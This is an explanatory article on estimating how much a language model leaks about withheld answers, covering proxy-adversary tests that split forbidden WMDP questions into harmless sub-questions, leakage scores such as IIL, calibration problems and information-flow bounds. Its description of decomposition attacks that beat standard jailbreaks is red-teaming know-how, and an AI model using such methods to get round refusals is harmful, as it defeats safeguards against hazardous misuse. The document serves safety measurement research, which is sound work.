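# Using Language Models as Simulated Adversaries to Estimate Information Leakage

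## How is a leakage test run and scored?

A language model can give answers that are each harmless yet together let a reader work out something the model was meant to withhold. A leakage test uses two models to estimate how much such answers reveal. The target model is the one under test, and it is meant to withhold the answer to a "forbidden" question. The proxy adversary, or "proxy", stands in for a person trying to piece that answer together. The tester asks the proxy the forbidden question twice, before and after giving it the target's answers to other, harmless questions. The measured gain is the improvement between the two attempts.

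In a toy example, a travel assistant must not tell Ana which city her surprise holiday is in, and the candidates are Lisbon, Oslo, Cairo and Toronto. Before reading any of the assistant's replies, a proxy gives each city a 25% probability. It then reads three replies, which say that Ana can leave her watch on London time, should bring shoes that grip on steep cobbles, and will want sunscreen. No reply names the city, yet the proxy now gives Lisbon 90%. It is difficult to turn this change into a score and to decide how far to trust the percentages.

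### The founding experiment

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. In outline, their procedure for each forbidden question is as follows.

1. The proxy reads the question with its answer options, and the tester records the probability it gives to the right option. This is the prior.
2. The proxy writes a few related questions, and the target answers them.
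3. From each reply the proxy extracts whatever bears on the forbidden question, because the replies are long and mostly beside the point.
4. The extracts go into a common pool, which the proxy can consult before it writes a second round of questions.
5. The proxy reads the forbidden question again, this time with the pool in front of it, and the tester records the new probability of the right option. This is the posterior.

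The proxy therefore has to ask, extract, and combine, and a failure at any of these steps can cause a low score. A gain measures what one proxy got out of one set of answers, so it is not an upper bound on what a better reader could get.

Glukhov and colleagues took the forbidden questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They chose it because its fixed options and single right answers let a tester measure the proxy's belief before and after. They kept only questions that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

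Calling these questions "forbidden" is a slight overstatement. The experts behind WMDP did not regard them as dangerous knowledge in themselves, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Claude Sonnet models answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. This weakens any claim about what real safeguards let through. It has less effect on the measurement, which needs only a question with a known answer that the proxy does not already have.

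Three small models served as proxies: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. The four targets were much larger. Two were ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The third, DeRTa, had extra training in refusal, and the fourth was a copy of the Llama target after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. All of these models date from around 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the experiment's method is more useful today than its numbers. For each question, the proxy had at most six exchanges with the target, in two rounds of three. Safety filters screened the exchanges, and when a filter blocked one, the proxy got nothing back. The team also skipped questions where the proxy already gave one option a probability of about 97% or more, since it usually had those right.

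### What the experiment found

On average, the proxies gained against all four targets, including the refusal-trained and unlearned ones. They gained more by pooling answers to related questions than by using a standard jailbreak method that Glukhov and colleagues adapted for comparison. The unlearning result deserves some caution because the team applied the procedure only to biology and cybersecurity material and lacked the resources to tune it. Unlearning cut the Llama model's overall WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%, but its chemistry score fell only from about 64% to 54%, so this target could still leak plenty of chemistry knowledge.

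On one question, Mistral-7B initially put 10% probability on the right option and 84% on a wrong one. After three answers from the target, it put 98.5% on the right option and almost nothing on that wrong one. Glukhov and colleagues chose this case to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities shift on a typical question.

They also describe failures. Sometimes the proxy's question left out necessary context, so the target could only reply that something was missing. This happened often in cybersecurity, where many questions depend on a specific piece of code. In chemistry, many questions ask for a bare fact, so there are no intermediate steps to ask about. The score is near zero in both situations, but in the first it is unrelated to how well the target withholds information.

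The proxies also differed, and Mistral-7B generally gained the most. The final paper shows this only in charts, but a preprint by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), gives figures from a smaller run with 35 biology questions, 64 chemistry questions and Llama-3.1-70B as the only target. On the team's leakage score, explained below, Mistral-7B averaged 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.59 and 0.38. A proxy that starts at 25% would have to end at about 81% to score 0.95, and at about 64% to score 0.59.

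It is hard to tell from the small run whether the proxies really differ. The standard error on Mistral's biology figure is 0.22, so the gap of 0.36 is only about one and a half times its uncertainty if we treat the two estimates as independent. The chemistry gap is smaller than its uncertainty. The final paper, with many more questions, reports significant differences, but warns that the proxies' scores are hard to compare because they have different abilities and start from different priors. A proxy that begins at 10% has much more room to improve than one that begins at 60%, so a higher score may mean that a proxy interpreted the target's answers better or just that it knew less at the start.

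### Four ways to score the same change

The most obvious score is the change in accuracy, where accuracy is the share of forbidden questions on which the proxy's top choice is right. Brown and colleagues call this difference uplift and calculate it as accuracy with the target's help minus the accuracy of a weak model working alone. In their newer experiment, with GPT-5 as the target and a proxy of 7 billion parameters, accuracy with help reached 45.3% on fifty biology questions selected because weak models got them wrong. This score is easy to understand but coarse. With fifty questions, each one is worth two percentage points, and the score doesn't change if the probability the proxy gives to an option it already favoured rises from 30% to 95%.

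Glukhov and colleagues report a second score, the share of initially wrong answers that the proxy later corrects. Unlike a rise in confidence alone, this score shows that the proxy changed its mind in the right direction, but it ignores right answers that become wrong. If a proxy answers 40 of 100 four-option questions correctly, then discards all its answers and guesses at random, it will correct about 15 of its 60 wrong answers by luck. It scores 25%, even though its accuracy has dropped from 40% to about 25%. A proxy can therefore score above zero without gaining any information, so readers also need to know how many right answers became wrong.

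The other two scores use the probabilities themselves. Write *p* for the prior on the right option and *q* for the posterior. The log ratio is

ln(*q* / *p*)

which registers any change in confidence, whether or not the top choice changes. Its weakness is that it looks only at proportions. A move from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the belief by nine, and so does a move from 0.001 to 0.009. Both score 2.20. In the first case the proxy has more or less learned the answer. In the second it still thinks the right answer is wildly unlikely, and a person in that position would act on something else.

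To fix this, Glukhov and colleagues multiply the log ratio by the posterior. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

IIL = *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

Now the first move scores 0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98 and the second 0.009 × 2.20 = 0.02. The table compares the four scores for single questions with four options.

| Belief in the right option | Change in accuracy | Counts as wrong-to-right? | Log ratio | IIL |
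|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.9 | +1 | yes | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 → 0.009 | 0 | no | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 → 0.985 (the case above) | +1 | yes | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 → 0.9 | 0 | left out | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 → 0.01 | −1 | left out | −4.50 | −0.04 |

The last row shows that the formula barely penalizes a proxy that was nearly sure of the right answer but abandoned it after reading the target's replies. The tiny posterior multiplies the large negative logarithm, so the product is close to zero. Glukhov and colleagues intend this asymmetry. From a provider's point of view, an adversary who ends up confident in a wrong answer is not a safety problem.

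However, this asymmetry can make answers that reveal nothing appear to leak information. Suppose the pooled answers are pure noise, and they move the proxy's belief in the right option from 0.5 to 0.99 on one question and from 0.5 to 0.01 on another. The average belief is still 0.5, but the scores are 0.68 and −0.04, for a mean of 0.32. The formula is convex in the posterior, so any random variation that leaves average belief unchanged gives a mean score above zero. A small positive average IIL is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless the tester also knows what the same proxy scores after reading irrelevant text.

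The prior also caps the score at ln(1/*p*), even for a proxy that ends up certain. The cap is 2.30 for a prior of 0.1, 1.39 for a prior of 0.25 and only 0.22 for a prior of 0.8, which illustrates the warning about unequal priors. A prior of one in a million followed by a posterior of 0.9 scores 12.3, enough to outweigh a dozen ordinary questions in an average, yet it is hard to tell whether such a small prior reflects what the proxy really believed.

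Scoring is cleaner when the secrets are harmless and planted. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) hid random numbers in a model's instructions and scored how well a trained decoder recovered them from unrelated output. Because the digits were drawn at random, the prior is one in ten per digit by construction and doesn't have to be elicited from the decoder. They report how often the decoder gets the whole number, how often it gets each digit, and the cross-entropy in bits, which measures how much uncertainty about the number remains given the probabilities the decoder assigned. Zero bits means full recovery. A uniform guess leaves about 3.32 bits per digit, so a higher figure means the decoder does worse than that. Unlike IIL, a log score like this fully penalizes confident mistakes.

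### When the question has no options

A multiple-choice test gives the proxy a list of candidate answers, which a real adversary would not have. The proxy only has to check those candidates, and it can sometimes pick the right one without knowing the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test where chance is 25%, and 41% on a harder ten-option version where chance is 10%. When they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of the models they tested fell by more than 20%. So a multiple-choice test can overstate what a proxy knows at both readings, and the difference between the readings may not match the difference measured without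 options.

To score answers to open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues recommend giving a grading model the reference answer and asking only whether the test answer matches it. On mathematics questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters using this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A model roughly four hundred times larger reached only 0.72 when it judged correctness without the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, the best models using the matching method agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

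Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have one right answer, which removed more than half of the original set. A forbidden question of the form "how would someone do this?" usually has several right answers, so matching against only one would mark real leakage as failure when the proxy gives another. They also did not test what happens when a model gives vague or multiple answers to improve its chance of a match. If a proxy hedges this way before and after reading the pool, the measured gain could be too high or too low.

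In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that holds private facts about a user writes a routine message, such as a dinner booking, in reply to a request. A second model, playing the recipient, reads only the request and the reply, then makes as many as three open-ended guesses at the user's private facts. If the reply asks for no added salt, for instance, the recipient may guess high blood pressure. A guess counts as right if it contains a term from a prepared list of names and synonyms for the condition.

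The tester then subtracts a control rate, which is how often the same recipient names the same condition after reading a reply from an assistant that never had the private facts. The control rate serves the same purpose as the prior in a multiple-choice test, and is arguably better because it also accounts for lucky guesses and hints from the user's ordinary background. When GPT-6.1-Sol was the assistant and was instructed to protect privacy, no reply contained a listed term. The recipient still identified the condition at a rate 25.2 percentage points above the control rate with three guesses, and 21.0 points above it with one.

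Those figures count a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies leads to a right guess, so the rate for a single message would be lower. They also depend on a strict word list. A recipient that guesses "a heart problem" when the list has only "hypertension" and its synonyms gets no credit, although it has gained some information. Each case is scored only yes or no, so a tester who wants a degree of belief needs another procedure.

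### How far can option probabilities be trusted as beliefs?

A multiple-choice test can measure the model's degrees of belief with almost no extra work. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the tester reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer should come. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that these probabilities roughly match how often each answer would appear if someone asked the same question many times. The method works only when the answer is a single token.

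*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that neither next-word training nor later tuning on human preferences requires a model's probability for an answer to match how often that answer is right. A model whose probabilities do match is called calibrated; for example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% are correct. The paper also notes that the probabilities of the options need not add up to one, because the model gives some probability to other text.

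This leftover probability can produce a false gain. Suppose only 20% of the proxy's probability initially falls on the four letters, spread evenly, so the right letter has 5%. After reading a pool of neat question-and-answer pairs, the proxy is more likely to reply with just a letter, and 90% falls on the four letters, still spread evenly. The right letter now has 22.5%. The raw probabilities give an IIL of 0.34, though the proxy has learned nothing about the answer. Dividing each option's probability by the total for all four removes this error. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured the effect of this choice in small models. Switching from raw to normalised probabilities changed the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.149 on average. In one case the calibration error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

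Normalising does not remove overconfidence, which *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found to be especially pronounced when the estimate comes from the answer token alone. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 20 models and found that many models tuned to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option whatever the question, so the probability hardly distinguishes reliable answers from unreliable ones.

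This directly affects the leakage score. Suppose the proxy in the holiday example has a fair prior of 20% on Lisbon and 40% on Cairo, and a fair posterior of 50% on Lisbon and 30% on Cairo, with the rest split evenly between the other two cities. The IIL is 0.46. If we exaggerate the proxy's confidence by cubing every probability and rescaling, Lisbon rises from 9% to 81% and the IIL is 1.78. That is nearly four times higher, even though the proxy read the same replies. Accuracy would change by the same amount in both cases, because the proxy's top answer switches from Cairo to Lisbon either way.

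Müller and colleagues name Mistral's models as an exception to the pattern. Two of the three proxies in the founding experiment came from Mistral, so some of the difference between proxies could reflect how each spreads its probability, as well as how well it reads text. No published results appear to check this for the leakage score. This possibility is one more reason to compare targets using a single proxy, so that at least the same distortion enters every score.

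When a proxy reasons before it answers, its first token may not be its answer. The token may be "Let" or "The". It may also be an "A" that is only the English article, an error that *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls misinterpretation. When Karmakar and Chatterjee let small models reason but scored the first character, measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%, and scoring the final answer instead recovered nearly all of it. A leakage test that made this mistake would report that a target is safe even if it leaks information.

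*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a model's probabilities over the meanings of its answers should be calibrated when the model can in effect predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first word. It usually can't do this on problems that require reasoning. Combining partial answers into a conclusion often requires reasoning, so probabilities read immediately can be taken before the proxy has combined them. Waiting until the reasoning is over helps only with some models. Müller and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still spread their probability over the options at that point, while gpt-oss and Magistral had collapsed onto one.

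The tester could ask the proxy how sure it is, but this looks like a bad idea for small models. On a hard ten-option test, the models that Karmakar and Chatterjee studied stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The wider literature is less settled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better, and shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers.

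Repeated sampling has the best record so far. The tester runs the proxy many times and takes the share of runs that end in a given answer as the proxy's belief in that answer. Of the four methods for long answers that Müller and colleagues compared, only this one was well calibrated, though it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. It also works for open-ended questions, if the tester can tell which answers mean the same thing, and for proxies whose token probabilities the tester can't see. Open models expose all their token probabilities, but according to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned only those of the 20 most likely tokens.

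Repeated runs take more computation and give only coarse estimates of belief. Müller and colleagues used ten runs per question, so they could measure beliefs only in steps of 10%. A proxy that never finds the answer in ten cold attempts has a prior of zero, which makes both the log ratio and IIL undefined because they divide by the prior. The tester then has to run many more attempts, add a small constant that partly determines the score, or go back to the plain difference.

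## Is the measured gain a lower bound on the true leakage?

The measured gain can exceed the true leakage because it depends partly on how badly the proxy did before reading the target's answers. If a small model improves by 20 percentage points after reading them, the answers do not necessarily reveal that much. The proxy's success after reading is a lower bound on the success of a better reader given the same answers.

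Suppose Ana's surprise city is equally likely to be any of the four, and the travel assistant gives only packing advice. It recommends sunscreen for Lisbon and Cairo, and a warm coat for Oslo and Toronto. Even a perfect reader can only narrow the choice to two cities and pick one, so it will be right half the time. A weaker proxy may do worse, but no proxy can average more than 50%. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures how much systems reveal about their secrets, call this ceiling the posterior Bayes vulnerability:

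*V* = sum over all replies of the largest *P*(city) × *P*(reply | city)

The largest product is 0.25 for each of the two replies, so *V* is 0.5.

The same limit applies when success means something other than naming the secret in one try. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose a payoff for each guess, so a reader can earn credit for being right within three tries, guessing part of a password, or naming a place near the true one. Any proxy's expected payoff is a lower bound on the expected payoff of the best rule for turning answers into guesses. But a tester can only estimate the proxy's expected payoff from a sample. If a proxy gets half of 126 questions right, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a safe lower bound is several points below 50%.

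The bound also holds only for readers who know at least as much as the proxy. A proxy that knows Ana hates the heat can beat 50%, and one that has seen her plane ticket will be right every time even if the assistant says nothing. Posterior success therefore reflects both what the answers revealed and what the proxy already knew. To separate the two, the tester has to subtract a prior success rate, but the resulting gain is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true leakage.

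### Why the gain can be too high

Suppose that 60% of the travel firm's customers go to Lisbon and 10% to Toronto, and that the assistant's replies always reveal the city. A perfect reader who knows the booking figures is right 60% of the time before reading the replies and 100% after, a gain of 40 points. A proxy without these figures always guesses Toronto before reading, so it is right 10% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time after reading, its gain is 80 points, twice the perfect reader's, even though it is less accurate both before and after.

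With log scores, it is possible to say exactly where the excess comes from. Write *p*(*a*) for the true frequency of each answer *a*, and *p*(*a* | *h*) for its true probability given the pooled answers *h*. Write *r*(*a*) for the proxy's prior and *s*(*a* | *h*) for its posterior. When the right answer is *a*, the gain is ln(*s*/*r*). Multiplying and dividing by the true probabilities gives

ln[*s*(*a* | *h*) / *r*(*a*)] = ln[*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*(*a*)] + ln[*p*(*a*) / *r*(*a*)] − ln[*p*(*a* | *h*) / *s*(*a* | *h*)]

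and averaging over many cases gives

average gain = mutual information + prior error − posterior error

Mutual information is how much the pooled answers reduce uncertainty, on average, for a reader whose probabilities are all correct. The prior error and the posterior error are each a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true probability to the proxy's, which is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Posterior error lowers the gain and prior error raises it, so the gain stays at or below the mutual information only if the posterior error is at least as large as the prior error. A tester usually can't check this.

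*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) makes the same point about a general estimator of mutual information. The estimator subtracts one estimated uncertainty from another. Each estimate can be too high but not too low, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

The table applies the identity to four equally likely cities and clues that fully identify the city. The answers then carry ln 4 = 1.386 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The mistaken proxies start with probability 0.7 on Lisbon and 0.1 on each other city, wherever Ana is going.

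| Proxy's prior | Posterior on the right city | Prior error | Posterior error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (0.25 each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Fair (0.25 each) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.051 | 1.335 |
| Mistaken (0.7 on Lisbon) | 0.95 | 0.430 | 0.051 | 1.765 |
| Mistaken (0.7 on Lisbon) | 0.4 | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.900 |

In the third row, the proxy gains only 0.31 nats when the city is Lisbon but 2.25 when it is any of the others, so the average gain is 27% more than all the information in the answers. Multiplying by the posterior, as the IIL formula does, reduces the average only to 1.68 nats. The fourth row has the same bad prior but a much worse reader, and its gain is too low. A prior can also be misleadingly low because the proxy refused to answer, which makes the gain just as hard to interpret.

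This puzzle predates language models. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider) describes an attacker who knows that a password is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has said A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 98% and B and C 1% each. The password is really C. The attacker tries A, the system rejects it, and B and C now have 50% each. The belief in C has risen fiftyfold, which counts as 5.64 bits, although two bits are enough to store the password. Clarkson and colleagues accept this result, arguing that a belief so wrong takes a lot of information to correct. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (Hussein, 2012) objects that the extra bits have no visible source, since the model contains only the attacker and the system. The identity suggests that the extra bits come from the informant's bad tip, and that most of the "leak" consists of correcting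 it.

Hussein proposes a bounded score, log₂(1 + *q*) − log₂(1 + *p*), where *p* and *q* are the prior and posterior on the truth. It lies between −1 and 1, and the password case scores 0.57. This prevents absurdly large scores, but the measured gain can still exceed the true leakage. With the four cities, a perfect reader with a fair prior scores 0.68. A proxy that starts with 97% on one fixed city and 1% on each of the others, then ends with 95% on the right one, averages 0.71, which is higher than the perfect reader's score.

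Measuring how certain the proxy becomes, instead of how close it gets to the truth, does not help either. The password attacker became less certain, so a measure of certainty gives a leak of −0.84 bits. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives an example in which a health database should answer "no", but a privacy filter randomly changes this to "yes". An attacker who sees the "yes" believes it with probability 2/3 and is wrong. If another filter changes the answer back to "no", a second attacker believes that with probability 5/9 and is right. Judged by confidence, the second filter made the data safer, even though it led to the correct guess. The paper therefore separates the attacker's belief from the baseline that the analyst uses to judge success. Leakage tests already do this, rightly, when they score the probability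 on the right option, but this scoring also lets the prior error into the gain.

When the tester drew the secrets at random, a better repair is to replace the proxy's prior with the correct one. This removes the prior error, so the measured gain equals the mutual information minus the posterior error and is a true lower bound. The proxy in the third row would score 1.335 instead of 1.765. Fairoze and colleagues planted random digits and gave their decoder only the text an ordinary user sees. They say their measurements are therefore a lower bound on what an adversary with access to the model's internals could extract. Because the secrets were random, this claim is sound, apart from sampling error.

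Sampling error can seriously limit lower bounds for long secrets. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method gives safe lower bounds for every possible distribution, then with *N* samples its bound will almost never exceed 2 ln *N* + 5 nats. For 126 samples this is about 14.7 nats, which is more than enough for a secret with four options but too low for twelve random digits, which contain 27.6 nats. A tester who knows how the secrets were drawn can avoid this limit, because the method no longer has to work for every distribution.

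### Learning the best guesser from examples

Even a valid lower bound may be far too low to be useful. An off-the-shelf proxy won't necessarily perform nearly as well as the best possible reader, and testing it on more questions only measures its own ability more precisely.

Black-box leakage estimation deals with this by training the guesser. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) run a system many times on known secrets, train classifiers to guess each secret from the output, and measure the classifiers' errors on held-out examples. Their learning rules approach the lowest possible error on any system as the number of examples grows. Romanelli and colleagues do the same for their more general payoffs.

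The number of examples needed depends on the method and the system. Cherubin and colleagues tested one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs. Counting how often each output went with each secret took 35,016 examples to get within 5% of the true minimum error. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which guesses the secret paired with the most similar output in its examples, took 333. On a system they designed to mislead the nearest-neighbour classifier, it needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method can be fastest on every system, so Cherubin and colleagues run several and keep the one that converges fastest.

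A trained guesser also shows that an attack exists. Cherubin and colleagues used the response times of European passport chips to guess whether a chip belonged to a particular passport. In two datasets, their classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, while an older tool found no evidence of leakage in either. With only about 1,000 examples, the 51% is hard to tell from luck, but the 54% is more persuasive.

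Most forbidden questions don't fit this procedure because their answers never change. Suppose a museum's chatbot must not reveal that a lighthouse was built in 1874. The tester can collect a thousand different pools of answers, but the label will always be 1874. A classifier will learn to output 1874 for any input, so it will be right every time, with or without the pool. Mutual information also fails, because the visitor is uncertain about the year but the label is constant. It is zero even if a visitor learns the exact year from the chatbot's answers.

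The tester could combine hundreds of different questions and treat the position of the right option as the secret. This produces varied labels, but a classifier trained on them has to learn the subject itself, because the link between the answers and the right option differs from question to question. The "best possible guesser" is also no longer well defined, because a guesser that knows every fact in the set would need no answers. Planted secrets avoid both problems. The tester can give the travel assistant a different city on each run, and a classifier can learn how its replies vary with the city. But such a test measures how well the target protects something in its instructions, which may be a poor guide to how well it withholds knowledge it learned in training.

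### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a reader with limited abilities. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. Shannon's theory puts no limit on computation, so under it the message contains full information about the sender's plans, even though it is almost useless to someone who can't break the code.

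Their measure, predictive V-information, takes a family V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. It finds the lowest average log loss that any method in the family achieves without the side information, then the lowest that any method achieves with it, and subtracts:

V-information = lowest loss without the answers − lowest loss with the answers

V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible method. For a smaller V, it depends on the reader, as a measure of leakage to a specified reader should. It also depends on the form of the answers. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense but raises V-information. Similarly, extracting the relevant lines from long replies can make a pool more useful to a proxy even though the target has revealed nothing more.

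V-information differs from an ordinary leakage test mainly in using the best method in the family both with and without the side information. A single proxy with fixed instructions supplies only one method each time, and that method may not be a good one. Xu and colleagues require that the reader be able to ignore the side information, so V-information is never negative, whereas a real proxy's guesses can get worse after it reads a confusing pool. Even in theory, though, the version for individual cases can be negative, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a sign that the model would have done better without the input.

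A tester could get closer to V-information by training one copy of the proxy to answer with the pools and another to answer without them, then comparing the two on new questions. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, but the guarantee weakens as the family gets more complex, and language models are very complex. The approach needs many labelled examples, so it has the lighthouse problem too.

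V-information is not always a lower bound on mutual information either. Suppose there are four equally likely cities, and every method in the family puts 95% on one city and splits the rest evenly. Before the clues, even the best method puts 95% on the wrong city three times out of four, for an average loss of 3.08 nats. After clues that identify the city, the loss is 0.05. The V-information is therefore 3.03 nats, more than twice the 1.39 nats that the answers contain. This can't happen if the family includes the correct prior, but it could realistically happen with the instruction-tuned models that Müller and colleagues found putting nearly all their probability on one option.

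### One reader or a whole set of readers

A developer would prefer a guarantee that covers every plausible adversary, and Glukhov and colleagues define one. A protection mechanism meets it if the expected IIL stays below a chosen limit for every prior in a specified set and every choice of *k* queries. Their experiment tried a few proxies, each with its own prior and queries. A low score from such a test can't confirm that a mechanism meets the guarantee, since another prior or set of queries might reveal more leakage. A high average score is evidence that the mechanism doesn't meet it, provided the proxy's prior is in the specified set and the proxy updates its beliefs sensibly.

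Checking every combination of queries quickly becomes impossible, so Glukhov and colleagues show how to build the guarantee from single exchanges when the mechanism treats each one in isolation. If one exchange can leak at most 0.1, six can leak at most 0.6 plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the adversary's prior.

The choice of priors in the set matters a lot, because the cap on IIL rises without limit as the prior on the truth shrinks. Clarkson and colleagues suggest allowing only priors that give every possibility at least a fixed fraction of an equal share. If that fraction is 40%, each of the four cities gets at least 0.1 and IIL can't exceed 2.30. That is still well above 1.39, so the restriction limits the excess but doesn't remove it.

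Quantitative information flow offers a true upper bound, called Bayes' capacity. It is the sum, over all possible replies, of the highest probability each reply has under any secret. The packing advice has a capacity of 2, so it can at most double a reader's expected success. According to *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025), this limit holds for any prior and any payoff. However, the theorem assumes that the secret is drawn from the reader's prior. With the uneven bookings, the proxy that always guessed Toronto could use the packing advice to raise its success rate from 10% to as much as 75%, far more than double. Calculating the capacity also requires the probability of every possible reply under every possible secret, which is infeasible for free text.

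### Using several proxies

A simple way to raise a lower bound is to give the same pooled answers to several proxies. Each proxy's expected posterior success is at most that of the best reader with the same knowledge, so the highest of these values is the tightest bound. Using several proxies helps most when they have different weaknesses.

Taking the highest *gain* is a mistake because it favours proxies with bad priors. If one proxy goes from 60% to 85% and another from 20% to 70%, the highest gain is 50 points. Subtracting the best prior from the best posterior is better, and gives 25 points. This follows the logic of V-information. Even this isn't a guaranteed lower bound, since another reader with the same background might have scored above 60% at the start.

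Picking the proxy with the highest score also biases the estimate upward. Suppose three proxies each have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors. On 126 questions, the highest of their scores will be nearly 4 points too high on average, by chance. Romanelli and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the guesser on one set of examples and scoring it on another. Their bound on the error from choosing badly grows with the number of candidates, so adding proxies calls for more data.

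Choosing the best proxy separately for each question is much worse. If three proxies guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time. With ten proxies, this rises to 94%. A tester who counts a leak whenever any proxy is right can therefore measure a large leak from blank pages. A real adversary has no answer key, so the tester has to choose proxies by a rule the adversary could apply, such as using one for chemistry and another for biology, and fix that rule before scoring it on new questions. Sampling more answers to the old questions isn't enough, because the rule may only reflect which proxy happened to answer those questions correctly.

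A tester with too few questions to set some aside can average the proxies' probabilities instead. On each question, the log loss of the average is never higher than the average of the individual losses. For example, if the correct answer is Lisbon and one proxy gives it 90% while another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, with a loss of 0.69 nats, while the two separate losses average 1.20 nats. The tester should average the priors in the same way, or the comparison will again use a bad reader for the predictions made before seeing the answers and a good one for those made after.

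## When does a weak proxy miss leakage?

Suppose Ana is going to Lisbon, and a proxy tries to infer this from the travel assistant's replies. It can fail in four ways. It may ask useless questions, such as how to fold a shirt, that yield no clues. It may ask good questions but extract the wrong facts, noting the sunscreen but missing the advice to leave her watch on London time. It may have the right facts but fail to combine them, guessing Cairo because of the sunscreen even though Cairo is not on London time. Or it may refuse to guess because that would spoil the surprise. In each case the measured gain is near zero, as it would be if the assistant had leaked nothing.

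A tester can rule out the first failure by giving several proxies the same pooled answers. None of the proxies chose the questions, so any difference between their scores comes from extracting, combining or refusing. If the tester also extracts the facts and gives the proxies a short list of them, only combining and refusing remain. The tester can count refusals separately, or avoid most of them by using a helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training. To study the questions, the tester keeps the same reader and changes the model that writes them.

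### Different readers of the same stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) provide the cleanest evidence that the reader matters. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed a second model two stories written with different secrets, plus one of the two words, and asked it which story the word belonged to. Random guessing scores 50%. No story contained its secret word, but the themes often gave it away. For example, when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

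By default, each model read its own stories. Holtzman and West also had Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 read the stories of all five main models. The table shows how often each reader picked the right story.

| Writer | Writer reads its own stories | Opus 4.6 reads them | DeepSeek V3.2 reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama 4 | 79% | 77% | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 67% |
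| Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 43% | 50% |

DeepSeek missed some of the leakage in its own stories, since Opus was right 87% of the time on the same text. DeepSeek also missed leakage in Sonnet's stories, where it was right 57% of the time, compared with 71% for Sonnet itself. A tester who used only DeepSeek might have concluded that Sonnet keeps secrets fairly well.

Opus beat DeepSeek by 9 to 12 points on each of the first four writers, which suggests that it is a better reader in general. But Llama and Sonnet did slightly better than Opus on their own stories, perhaps because a model tends to make the same associations when it reads as when it writes. These gaps are only 3 and 4 points, so they may be noise.

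Both outside readers ranked the five writers in the same order, with DeepSeek leaking the most and GPT-5.4 the least. When each model read its own stories, Llama leaked the most and DeepSeek ranked third. These results support using one common proxy to compare targets, even if it is too weak to measure all the leakage.

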